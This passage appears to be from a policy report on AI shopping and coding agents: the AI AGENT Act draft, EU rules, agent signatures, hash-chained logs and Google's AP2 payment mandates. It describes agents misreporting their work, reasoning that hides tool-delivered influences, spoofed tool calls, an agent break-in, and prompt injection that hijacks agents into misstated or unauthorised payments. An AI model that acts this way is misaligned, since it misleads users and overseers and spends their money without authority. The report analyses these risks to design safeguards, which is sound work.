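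The security argument is reasonable in principle, since a hijacked agent inside a customer's account could do real damage. But Amazon's evidence against Comet was weak. Its expert could not fully replicate the risks researchers had reported, according to Perplexity, and only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The Ninth Circuit was also unpersuaded by the argument that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, partly because users had chosen to shop that way. It held that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

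Amazon's strongest demand is probably that agents identify themselves. A store that knows it is dealing with an agent can watch for unusual orders or ask the customer to confirm them. An agent can prove its identity cryptographically. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so a provider that expects a block has good reason to hide its agent. Providers would have less reason to do this if platforms could refuse an agent only on stated grounds.

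### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, proposes such a bargain. Large platforms would have to admit agents, and the agents would have to register and accept legal duties to their users. In July, Warner announced the bill itself, S. 5051, which is not law. His *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) lists the same main parts: access to major platforms, a duty to act in users' best interests, privacy and security requirements, a federal registry and technical standards. It mentions no change from the June draft, which is the source of the detailed terms below.

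To qualify as what the draft calls a "custodial user agent", an agent must have the user's express authority to deal with a large platform, and that authority must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. An agent that uses a person's full login, with no record of what it may do, would probably not qualify.

A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. The rules cover online shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services, among others. Each large platform would have to maintain an interface through which the user's chosen agent could shop, post and change account settings on the same terms as the user, but with no greater access than the user has. If the platform connects an agent of its own, it would also have to offer competing agents a connection that works equally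 well.

A platform could refuse an agent on any of four grounds:

- The agent's provider has not registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.
- The agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity.
- The customer has withdrawn consent.
- The agent fails the platform's privacy and security standards.

To refuse an agent on the last ground, the platform must file its standards with the FTC, which publishes them. The standards may be no stricter than reasonably necessary to counter a threat. If the platform refuses an agent, it must give its reasons to the FTC and the provider. The provider then has 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft puts that figure in brackets as still undecided. The platform may keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may grant access if the refusal was arbitrary or if the platform's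 own information did not support it.

Platforms could also charge for heavy use or limit it, in proportion to their costs and risks. They could not change their interfaces or terms to shut agents out unreasonably.

Under these rules, Amazon could not have excluded Muse merely because it preferred not to take part. It could still have refused if Meta had not registered. It could also have objected to how Muse handles credentials, but it would have had to write down a standard first and defend it if Meta appealed.

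### Duties to the user

Registration can begin with the provider's own statement that it complies, and the FTC or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate it. The draft is unclear about whether the agent must wait for the result. It also treats people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist with a home-made shopping assistant would have to register.

A registered agent would owe its user a duty of loyalty. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would also owe a duty of care, judged by what an ordinarily prudent person would do in its position. It could use personal data only for the service the user requested, not for advertising or profiling. No contract or click-through consent could waive any of this.

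The agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, except any the user had told it to delete. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user had specifically agreed and could withdraw that agreement. The second agent would owe the user the same duties. The travel assistant from the previous section would therefore need the user's approval before bringing in another company's scheduling agent.

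The draft would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to identify open protocols within 180 days, or write model standards where none exist, for several kinds of service and for delegation itself. The delegation standards would cover credentials with limited scope, checks of an agent's identity and registration, immediate revocation, and records that an auditor can examine. But platforms would have to document their interfaces for competing agents within 120 days, two months before NIST's deadline, so some might have to rebuild those interfaces to fit the standards.

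### Objections to the bill

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers University, supports the bill's aim but doubts that the technology is ready. Goodman argues that even well-meaning providers can't fully control what their agents do. A poor plan or a badly chosen tool early in a task can lead to further errors that are hard to detect. The bill also depends on reliable records of what an agent did and why, a dependable way for users to withdraw consent, and better security than agents have now. A model's account of its own reasoning is too unreliable to serve as such a record. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to any one of them.

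The draft requires less than this criticism suggests, because the records must cover an agent's actions but not its reasons. Software outside the model can log that an agent opened three product pages and bought from the second. That log would show whether the agent made a purchase the user had forbidden. But it would be much less useful for judging the agent's loyalty, because an agent that misjudged the user's taste could produce the same log as one that favoured a seller who paid its provider.

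Goodman makes a similar point about loyalty. People weigh price against quality, status and ethics, often without saying so, and an agent has to infer much of how they do it. If it guesses wrong, a court may struggle to tell an honest mistake from self-dealing. The ban on acting against a user's directions is easier to apply, at least when the user has given an instruction as plain as "don't buy it".

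Goodman does not think the bill fails because it is early, since legal requirements can push companies to develop the missing methods if the responsible institutions have enough capacity. There are also precedents for forcing a dominant company to open its network. In 1968, US regulators ruled that the telephone monopoly had to let customers attach their own devices to its lines, which led to new competition and products. The comparison somewhat understates the risk of agents, because a faulty agent, unlike a faulty telephone, could empty its owner's bank account.

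Amazon's petition against the Perplexity ruling argues on security grounds that the owner of a system knows its weaknesses best and should decide who enters. The draft accepts part of this argument by letting the platform write the security standards and exclude an agent while the provider fixes a problem. It may even lean too far towards platforms. The FTC could overturn a refusal only if it was arbitrary or unsupported, so a platform with good lawyers could probably write demanding standards and keep rivals out while they appealed.

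The draft leaves liability mostly open, including who bears the loss when an agent makes a bad payment. Users could complain to the FTC, which could fine a company for each person affected, but the draft does not expressly give users a right to sue. It attributes an agent's violations to the provider when they form "a pattern or practice", and buying one unwanted shirt would not meet that test. For losses from fraud, misuse or honest mistakes, it sets up a working group of federal agencies to develop proposals. The group's task covers harm to businesses and the government but does not mention consumers.

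The FTC would handle nearly everything else. It would write the rules, register providers, recognise certifiers, hear appeals about access and fees, and assess whether platforms and agents comply. Outside certifiers could do some of the checking, and a certified agent would be presumed to meet its duties unless an opponent showed otherwise. Goodman worries more about the agency's independence. In Trump v. Slaughter (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. An FTC under political pressure would control, through its register, which agents may enter the country's largest platforms.

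Goodman thinks the bill avoids the most serious free-speech objections by focusing on commerce. But the draft also lets agents manage posts and interactions on social networks. A network could argue, as platforms have before, that the government may not interfere with how it presents speech.

### Access rules in Europe

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already opens large platforms to outsiders. Its main duties have applied since March 2024 to companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, including Amazon for its marketplace. A user of such a platform can authorise another company to receive the data their activity generates, free of charge and in real time. An agent provider could use this right to obtain a customer's order history from Amazon.

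The DMA's interoperability duties require the makers of designated operating systems and virtual assistants to let rivals use the same features their own products use, and require designated messaging services to connect with competitors that ask. Neither duty gives a user's agent a general right to place an order in a shop. The AI AGENT Act would therefore go further than the DMA on buying, though it follows the same approach. Goodman warns that the DMA's interoperability rules have been hard to enforce in cases involving Meta and Apple.

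### Publishers and AI search

Publishers have a related problem with AI search, which can answer a reader's question from a page without the reader visiting it. Their most common control is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) may fetch. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to gather text for training models, OAI-SearchBot to supply its search engine, and ChatGPT-User to fetch live information when answering a user's question. Because these crawlers are separate, a publisher can refuse training and still appear in search.

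Amazon also uses robots.txt. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added ChatGPT-User to its list of blocked visitors, after earlier steps against crawlers from Meta, Google, Perplexity and others. As eMarketer notes, Amazon's entries are not legally binding, and a crawler can ignore them. The file lists crawlers and agents by name, so it has no effect on an agent that looks like an ordinary visitor. It also can't control what a search company does with a page it has already copied.

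## Can anyone reconstruct what an agent did, and on whose authority?

Someone may later need to find out what an agent did on a platform, whether or not the platform admitted it. They can do this only if software recorded the agent's actions at the time. An action record is a log entry that shows what an agent did, when, with which tool and on whose authority. The table shows two sample records, one for a search through a mailbox and one for a change to a program's code.

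| Field | Search task | Code change |
|---|---|---|
| User | Account u-2207 | ada@myorg.com |
| Agent and version | Mail assistant 2.3, copy 81f0 | cursor-agent 1.0 in Cursor 3.5.33, running Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | "Find my flight confirmation for March 12" | Ticket FIN-3678: limit how often customers' software can send orders |
| Authority relied on | Access token with the scope "read mail", from the user's consent on December 1 | Ada's login, which can change this project |
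| Tool call | Search mail, 09:14:03 | Write to a file |
| Inputs | "flight confirmation", March | The file rate_limit.py and the new code |
| Result | Two messages found, one opened | File changed and saved to the project as commit bf02510 |
| Approval | None required for reading | Reviewed by ada@myorg.com |

The mailbox search is a made-up example. The code change comes from *Agentic process evidence* (2026), by Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog, except for the authority row, because their format has no dedicated field for authority. This gap is serious because in the shirt case, a record with "do not buy" in one row and a weeks-old token permitting checkout in another would have shown immediately how the order went through.

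The format has separate fields for the model an application requested and the model that actually ran, since these can differ. It also names an accountable owner and any reviewers. In the example, Ada is both owner and reviewer, so the record shows that a person approved the change but not that anyone independent reviewed it.

One record rarely covers a whole job. Ada's change took three sessions with the agent, but the project's ordinary history shows only the final code. Kainan and Hershman propose software that logs each session and, when the developer saves the change, signs a statement listing the change and its logs. An investigator can then trace a faulty change to every session behind it, and a company can refuse to release any change that lacks a signed statement. Kainan and Hershman describe the design but report no results from using it.

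The logging software has to run where the agent can't access it, because a log that the agent can edit is weak evidence of what it did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Kainan and Hershman cite investigators who found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

### Whose agent was it?

A company can easily identify the user and the agent in its own logs, but a website that receives a request from an unfamiliar agent may not know either. Chan, Wei and colleagues argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that training agents to behave well won't solve problems like this. They call for agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it affects its surroundings. They compare this to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well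 as driver training. The infrastructure would attribute actions to agents and people, govern how agents deal with others, and help detect and repair harm, for example by rolling back an action.

One of three proposed tools for attribution is identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legal identity, such as a person or a company. Someone authenticates the identity and then attaches it to the agent, much as a registry connects a number plate to a driver. The link doesn't have to be public, and it doesn't settle who is responsible. If an employee's agent causes harm, the employee, the manager who reviewed its work and the company might each bear some of the blame.

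Certification attaches checkable claims to an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human review and how it handles sensitive information. Its value depends on the certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

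An agent identifier is a unique label for one agent instance, meaning the agent as it runs for a particular user, with its own history and tools. Thousands of people may use the same shopping agent, and the identifier distinguishes the instance that made a particular purchase. It can also carry the agent's certificates and connect helper agents to the agent that created them. An OAuth token can't do this across services, because each service issues its own. But identifiers also help attackers, because someone who learns which websites a particular agent visits can plant prompt injections there.

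### How an agent signs its requests

The user-agent string, which Amazon and Perplexity fought over, is a poor identifier because any software can copy it. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), Meunier and Major, of Cloudflare and Google, draft a standard based on digital signatures. The agent provider holds a private key for creating signatures and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them.

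1. The provider publishes its public keys at a web address it controls.
2. The agent adds three lines to its request. They contain the provider's address, the signature, and details such as when the signature expires.
3. The website fetches the public keys from that address and keeps a copy for later requests.
4. If a key matches the signature, the website knows that a holder of that provider's key signed the request. It can then admit, limit or block the provider's agents.

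A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, adds a "card" on which an agent's operator publishes its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect.

A valid signature identifies a web address, not a user or a task. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A signature can also be weak evidence of what the agent did. At a minimum, it covers the website's name and the provider's address. If it covers nothing else, anyone who captures a signed request to view a shirt could attach the same signature to a request to buy one, and it would remain valid until it expired. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent can also sign the exact page and the content of the request, which would make the signature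 far more useful in a dispute, but the draft doesn't require this.

### Evidence that crosses company boundaries

A shop that recognises the provider's signature still can't tell whether the user wanted the shirt. In Fortune, Luitel sets out five conditions for evidence that several companies can rely on:

- **Binding of account, agent and task.** The agent provider signs a record of which account approved the task and which agent received the authority.
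- **Task-specific limits.** The provider sends the signed, user-approved rules described earlier, such as "buy nothing", and also keeps the user's original words.
- **Linkage across the transaction.** A random task reference travels with every request, and every company involved stores it.
- **A check before each action.** The retailer compares the purchase with the signed rules. A bank transfer or a release of medical records could also require fresh confirmation from the user.
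- **Tamper-evident records.** Each company keeps its records in a form that exposes later changes.

Under these conditions, the retailer would have logged the refused shirt order with the rule it applied, the time and the outcome. The user would have received a short receipt showing that the agent had tried to check out and the retailer had blocked it. If the retailer had skipped the check, an investigator could have used the task reference to find the failure. The reference gives no authority by itself, so someone who stole it couldn't use it to buy anything.

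The scheme depends heavily on the agent provider, which writes the rules, signs them and stores the user's original instruction. The provider may also be the company at fault. An investigator can compare the rules with the instruction only if the provider hands it over, so users would be wise to keep their own copy.

No current system meets all five conditions. Google's AP2 meets some of them for payments. The AI AGENT Act would require agents to keep records but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. NIST published a draft concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, but its proposed first effort covers agents inside organisations, so work on consumer agents that deal with outside shops would come later.

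### What a tamper-evident log can show

Engineers can make a log tamper-evident with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash-chained log, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ its fingerprint and H the hash function, then

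hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The agent provider's log of the shirt order might look like this, with invented fingerprints of four characters instead of the usual 64:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 User: find a shirt for less than $30, do not buy it | 0000 | 7c3a |
| 2 | 10:04 Agent opened the page of a $28 shirt | 7c3a | 19f4 |
| 3 | 10:06 Agent placed an order | 19f4 | b082 |

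Suppose the provider later removes "do not buy it" from entry 1. The fingerprint of that entry changes, say to e55d, but entry 2 still contains 7c3a, so anyone who checks the log will notice the mismatch. The provider could hide this by recalculating every fingerprint, which would make the log consistent again but change its last fingerprint from b082. Someone outside the company, such as the user or the retailer, could catch the change only if they had received b082 before it was made.

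A hash chain can't show that the first entry was true. If the provider's software had recorded the instruction as "find a shirt and buy it", the chain would have preserved the error. It also can't reveal an action that no software logged. Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature also doesn't show that a statement is complete or true. Often the best way to check one company's log is to compare it with another company's. If the provider's log stopped at entry 2, for example, the retailer's record of the order would expose the omission.

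### Why a model's own account is weaker evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an agent's log can include that text. The text may not fully explain why the agent ordered the shirt, because the model writes it and can leave out something that influenced the decision. A tool log, by contrast, comes from the software that ran the tool.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, measured such omissions in 15 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They asked the models about contested questions, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and included a hint about the user's own views. The same hint, word for word, appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as an email chain. For the answers that followed the user's views, they counted how often the model's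 reasoning mentioned a decision to do so.

All 15 models mentioned the hint less often when it came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Agents get much of their information through tools, so an investigator who relies on their reasoning may miss what swayed them. The experiment concerned opinions rather than purchases, and another language model judged the reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to a shopping agent.

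The summary an agent gives at the end of a job has similar problems. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and finds that, on average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More worryingly, reports left out more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

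Some reports are also false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions that found episodes of misaligned behaviour, 22.58% of which were inaccurate self-reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a sensible remedy from earlier research, which is to tie each report to the commands that ran, the lines that changed and a check of the final state. A claim that "all tests pass" would then come with the test output.

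An agent's written reasoning can still give an investigator a lead. If the agent wrote that it took "find" to mean "buy", the provider knows what to fix. But the tool log is better evidence of whether the agent bought anything.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require logs from "high-risk" AI systems, which include some agents. Three of its articles matter most here:

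- Under *Article 12*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.
- Under *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, as published by Mishcon, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at work.

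Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, not for agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that providers of high-risk agents will still be legally required to make the chain of authorisation reconstructible. That is a plausible reading of the Act's traceability requirement, but a provider could dispute it because Article 12 doesn't mention authorisation.

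None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, moved their start to December 2, 2027 for systems used in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. For AI in certain regulated products, the duties start on August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

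Many agents will have no logging duty even then. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category, so the duty depends on whether each agent counts as high-risk. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* contrasts an agent that summarises internal documents, which may have few duties, with one that screens job applicants, which may be high-risk. An agent that buys shirts or searches a personal mailbox will probably not count as high-risk. Nor will many coding agents, because, as Kainan and Hershman note, the rules don't automatically cover a tool that developers use to build other products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that agents outside the high-risk category must still disclose that they are AI, but this doesn't help anyone reconstruct what an agent did. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026)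 warns that systems with significant real-world effects could therefore escape the Act's core duties.

Draft guidance could classify more agents as high-risk than providers expect. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's advertising promoted them. The guidelines also note that deployers can take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, as an employer might by using a document summariser to rank applicants. The guidelines are not final and will not be binding, but a company that sells an agent for "any office task" has reason to start planning its logs.

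Agents that people run on their own computers fit the EU AI Act poorly. *Right to History* (2026) argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider controls the log, and proposes software that would let individuals keep verifiable records themselves. Keeping these records would be voluntary for most of them, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

### Records as surveillance

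A full record of an agent's actions is also a record of its user. The mailbox search above reveals one trip, and a year of such records could reveal the user's illnesses, debts and friendships. Kainan and Hershman's sample record shows that Ada's job began at 08:51:02 and ended at 09:10:44, and the session logs contain every prompt. An employer could collect these records to trace faulty code and later use them to judge how fast Ada works. Article 26 would require the employer to tell staff about the agent only if the agent was high-risk.

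Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to people can endanger those people and deter them from whistleblowing or expressing new ideas. One remedy is selective disclosure, in which an agent reveals only what the other party needs. It might prove that a real person is responsible for it without giving the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when necessary, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request the name and on what grounds. The intermediary's list of people and their agents would also be a target for thieves.

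Luitel's task reference carries a similar risk, because even a random number can link a person's activity across several services. Luitel therefore recommends in Fortune that each reference be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in that task.

Retention limits reduce how much data can leak or be misused, but they can also destroy evidence. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, so a provider may have to delete some logs sooner. Under the AI AGENT Act, users could have their records deleted, which might erase a user's only proof of having told the agent not to buy.

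As a compromise, Kainan and Hershman suggest that a company delete the detailed logs but keep the signed statement about them. The statement lists the owner, the result and a fingerprint of each log, but not the prompts. But once the logs are gone, nobody can check whether the statement described them correctly.

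## How do payment systems prove what a buyer authorised?

When an agent's order arrives, a shop and a payment firm need evidence of what the buyer authorised so they can decide whether to accept it. A mandate can supply that evidence, because it is a digitally signed record of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay, and under what limits. An action record usually comes too late for this decision, since it shows what the agent has already done.

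The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, sets rules for creating and checking mandates. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers purchases that the user approves on the spot and purchases that the agent completes while the user is away. It leaves product catalogues and checkout details to the commerce protocols described earlier.

### Five roles and a consent screen

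AP2 divides a purchase among five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds products, fills the basket and completes the purchase.
- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment and checks that the agent may use it.
- The **merchant** provides the basket and checks that the agent may buy those items.
- The **merchant payment processor** handles the payment and checks that it belongs to that basket.
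- The **trusted surface** is the screen on which the user reads and approves the terms.

A card network and the bank that issued the card may also take part. One company can play several of the five roles, or all of them.

The trusted surface must not run on a language model. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A malicious web page could trick an agent into telling the user that a ticket costs $50 while preparing a mandate for $500. If the agent also ran the consent screen, it could show $50 there too. Ordinary software that displays the mandate directly would show $500.

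The same rule covers the checks that follow. A merchant may use a language model to talk to shopping agents, but fixed code must determine whether a mandate is valid.

### Two mandates, each open or closed

The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network, and covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card. Because the two are separate, the payment firms don't need to see the basket.

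Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one particular basket or payment. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that nobody has chosen yet. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two kinds of limit: a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items with quantities. The *Payment Mandate* adds limits on the amount, payee, card and date. For repeated purchases, it also adds limits on frequency and total spending.

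The merchant and the payment firms always receive a closed mandate. The user approves it if present. Otherwise, the agent signs it and attaches the open mandate that the user approved earlier.

### Buying a ticket with the user present

Suppose a user wants one concert ticket for at most $150, bought before December 20. A digital wallet acts as the credential provider. With the user present, the purchase goes as follows:

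1. The agent fills a basket with one ticket, which costs $140 including fees. The merchant signs the basket and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent picks a card from the wallet and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the drafts to the user, who approves them with a check such as a fingerprint scan. It then signs them.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet. The wallet checks it and returns a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
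5. The agent sends the payment token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with its current basket and asks its processor to take the payment.
6. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket. It issues a signed payment receipt, and the merchant issues a signed checkout receipt.

Neither mandate includes the $150 limit, because the user has seen and agreed to the $140 total. The bank can still require extra confirmation, as it can for an ordinary online purchase. AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary checkout page could often serve the same purpose in this mode, since the user approves the final basket.

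### How a hash binds the payment to the basket

The hash functions described in the previous section link the two mandates. Let B be the merchant's signed basket and H(B) its fingerprint. The Checkout Mandate stores the fingerprint as its checkout hash, and the Payment Mandate stores it as its transaction ID, so

checkout hash = transaction ID = H(B)

Say the fingerprint of the ticket basket is 5f2e, again shortened to four characters. An attacker who steals the Payment Mandate might try to use it for $140 headphones. The headphone basket has a different fingerprint, say c07d, so the processor has to refuse. The merchant also can't raise the price to $145 after the user signs, because the changed basket's fingerprint would no longer match.

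The fingerprint also protects the user's privacy, as long as nobody can guess the basket behind it. A concert hall, for example, sells only a few kinds of ticket, so a payment firm could calculate the fingerprint of every likely basket and look for a match. AP2 prevents this by requiring random data in the merchant's signature.

### Buying the same ticket while the user is away

In the second mode, the user approves limits first and the agent signs the basket later.

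1. The agent drafts the limits: one ticket from a list of acceptable tickets, from this merchant, for at most $150, with payment before December 20. It repeats back to the user what it expects to buy.
2. The trusted surface displays the limits. The user approves them with a security check, and the trusted surface signs an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
3. The user leaves. When tickets go on sale, the agent fills a $140 basket and the merchant signs it.
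4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate with its own private key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the wallet, which returns a payment token. It then sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the merchant.

The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. The open Payment Mandate contains the fingerprint of the open Checkout Mandate, which links the two. Each closed mandate contains the fingerprint of the open mandate it relies on, so nobody can later pair the closed mandate with more generous limits.

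| Party | Checks with the user present | Extra checks with the user away |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet, and the card network if involved | The Payment Mandate carries a valid signature for the user | The agent's key matches the open mandate; the amount, payee and date are within the limits |
| Merchant | The Checkout Mandate carries a valid signature and matches the latest basket | The merchant and the ticket are on the approved lists |
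| Payment processor | The payment token belongs to this basket | The payment also matches the open Checkout Mandate |

If the ticket cost $160, a hijacked agent could still sign a closed mandate for it, but the wallet would have to reject the mandate. The agent would then get a signed receipt stating the error, which provides evidence of the refused purchase.

### Where advance limits can fail

An agent can easily turn a price limit into a rule, but other wishes are harder to convert. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. The standard Checkout Mandate has no limit for closeness. It identifies acceptable items by ID, so the agent has to work out which tickets count as close and list their IDs. If the tickets aren't on sale yet, those IDs may not exist.

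Developers can define new limits, such as a seating zone. But a merchant that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as unmet, and can then ask for the user to return and approve the final basket. This is safe, though tickets may sell out before the user returns.

Long tasks also require long-lasting authority. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. A user waiting for concert tickets might need a mandate that lasts for weeks, and a hijacked agent could spend up to the mandate's limit at any point during that time.

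Repeated use is a more serious problem. Suppose the agent buys a $150 ticket and then presents the same open mandate with a second basket. Each basket contains one acceptable ticket at an acceptable price, so each can pass the checks on its own, and the user pays $300. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, but the design treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a rule the agent must follow is weak protection. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that fixed code outside the model check each closed mandate before signing it. Wallets, card networks and processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to. AP2's documentation describes the worst-case loss as "strictly bounded", which is true only if someone counts the purchases made under each open mandate.

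The specification is also inconsistent about units. It states amounts in cents, so a $150 limit is 15000, but its example of an amount limit is 100.50, which looks like dollars. A wallet that treated 15000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what the user approved.

### Checking the evidence in a dispute

Suppose the user later disputes the $140 charge. An investigator collects both mandates and both receipts and, under AP2, does the following:

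1. Repeats the merchant's checks on the Checkout Mandate, including any limits.
2. Calculates the basket's fingerprint again from the basket itself.
3. Confirms that the checkout receipt contains the fingerprint of the closed Checkout Mandate.
4. Checks the Payment Mandate against the basket's fingerprint.
5. Confirms that the payment receipt contains the fingerprint of the closed Payment Mandate.

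If everything matches, the investigator can use the mandates as evidence of what the user and each company saw. For example, a merchant couldn't claim afterwards that the basket had included ticket insurance, because it signed a basket without any.

AP2 doesn't define a dispute procedure or set out who bears the loss, which depends on law and the card networks' rules. It also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how an investigator can obtain it. The agent or the merchant may be able to supply the Checkout Mandate, and the agent, the wallet, the card network or the processor may be able to supply the Payment Mandate. Neither list includes the user, so someone who stops using an agent may have to ask its provider or the merchant for proof of their own purchase. The specification suggests that companies could retrieve a Checkout Mandate automatically by its transaction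 ID, but leaves the method for later.

To keep a mandate as evidence, a company has to store the original encoding, because a reformatted copy may have a different fingerprint.

AP2 also has no defined way for one agent to pass a user's signed limits to another, such as when a travel assistant asks a specialist agent to buy a ticket. The narrowing schemes described earlier might fill this gap, but merchants and wallets would have to agree on one.

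### What a valid signature can't show

A valid mandate shows what someone approved, but it can't show that the agent understood the request, because the agent drafts the mandate and AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants.

Suppose the user asks for a Friday concert ticket and mentions that it is for a parent who can't stand for long. The agent drafts a mandate for a standing ticket on Friday at $140. The user sees the right concert, the right day and a fair price, and approves the mandate by touching the fingerprint sensor. Every signature is valid and every fingerprint matches. In a dispute, the evidence would show that the user approved a standing ticket, and the merchant would have done nothing wrong.

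The user's original words might show the agent's mistake, but a mandate doesn't include them. AP2 deliberately keeps users' conversations with their agents private. This is sensible because a ticket seller doesn't need to know about a parent's health. The agent provider can still store the conversation, as in Luitel's scheme.

An agent can stay within its limits and still serve the user badly. An agent with a $150 limit could buy a $149 seat behind a pillar when a better one cost $90. AP2 is designed on the assumption that prompt injection could cause such a purchase, and it relies on the limits to contain the loss.

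AP2 allows two arrangements for signing a mandate. In one, the user holds a credential from an outside issuer, and merchants trust the issuer to ensure that the consent screen works properly. In the other, merchants trust the agent provider, which shows the consent screen in its own app and signs the mandate with its own key. The provider must keep that key out of the agent's reach. With this second arrangement, the user does not need to get a credential first, but the signature proves only that the provider vouched for the user's approval. The mandate is therefore weak evidence if the user accuses the provider of faking or mishandling that approval.

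AP2's documentation presents signed intent as the answer to purchases that an agent makes by "hallucinating". This is a good answer when nobody approved the purchase. In the shirt case, the agent would have had no mandate, so a merchant following AP2 would have refused the order. But signed intent doesn't help when the user approves a mistaken draft, and it can't stop an agent that pays through a store's ordinary web pages, where nobody asks for a mandate.

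The sample programs in AP2's documentation use mock payment providers, so they demonstrate the steps but can't show how well mandates would work in a dispute between a real customer, merchant and bank.

### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the donation keeps the protocol community-led and independent of any one platform. Two FIDO working groups, one on agent authentication and one on payments, will continue to standardise it. Merchants and wallet companies that compete with Google may accept the protocol more readily under a neutral owner.

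FIDO is also receiving Verifiable Intent, a standard that Google developed with Mastercard and that works with AP2. It logs the agent actions that a user has authorised, so that companies can establish afterwards who is accountable. Google calls the log "tamper-proof", but like the tamper-evident logs described earlier, it would still preserve a mistake in the first entry.

### Spending controls from Visa and Mastercard

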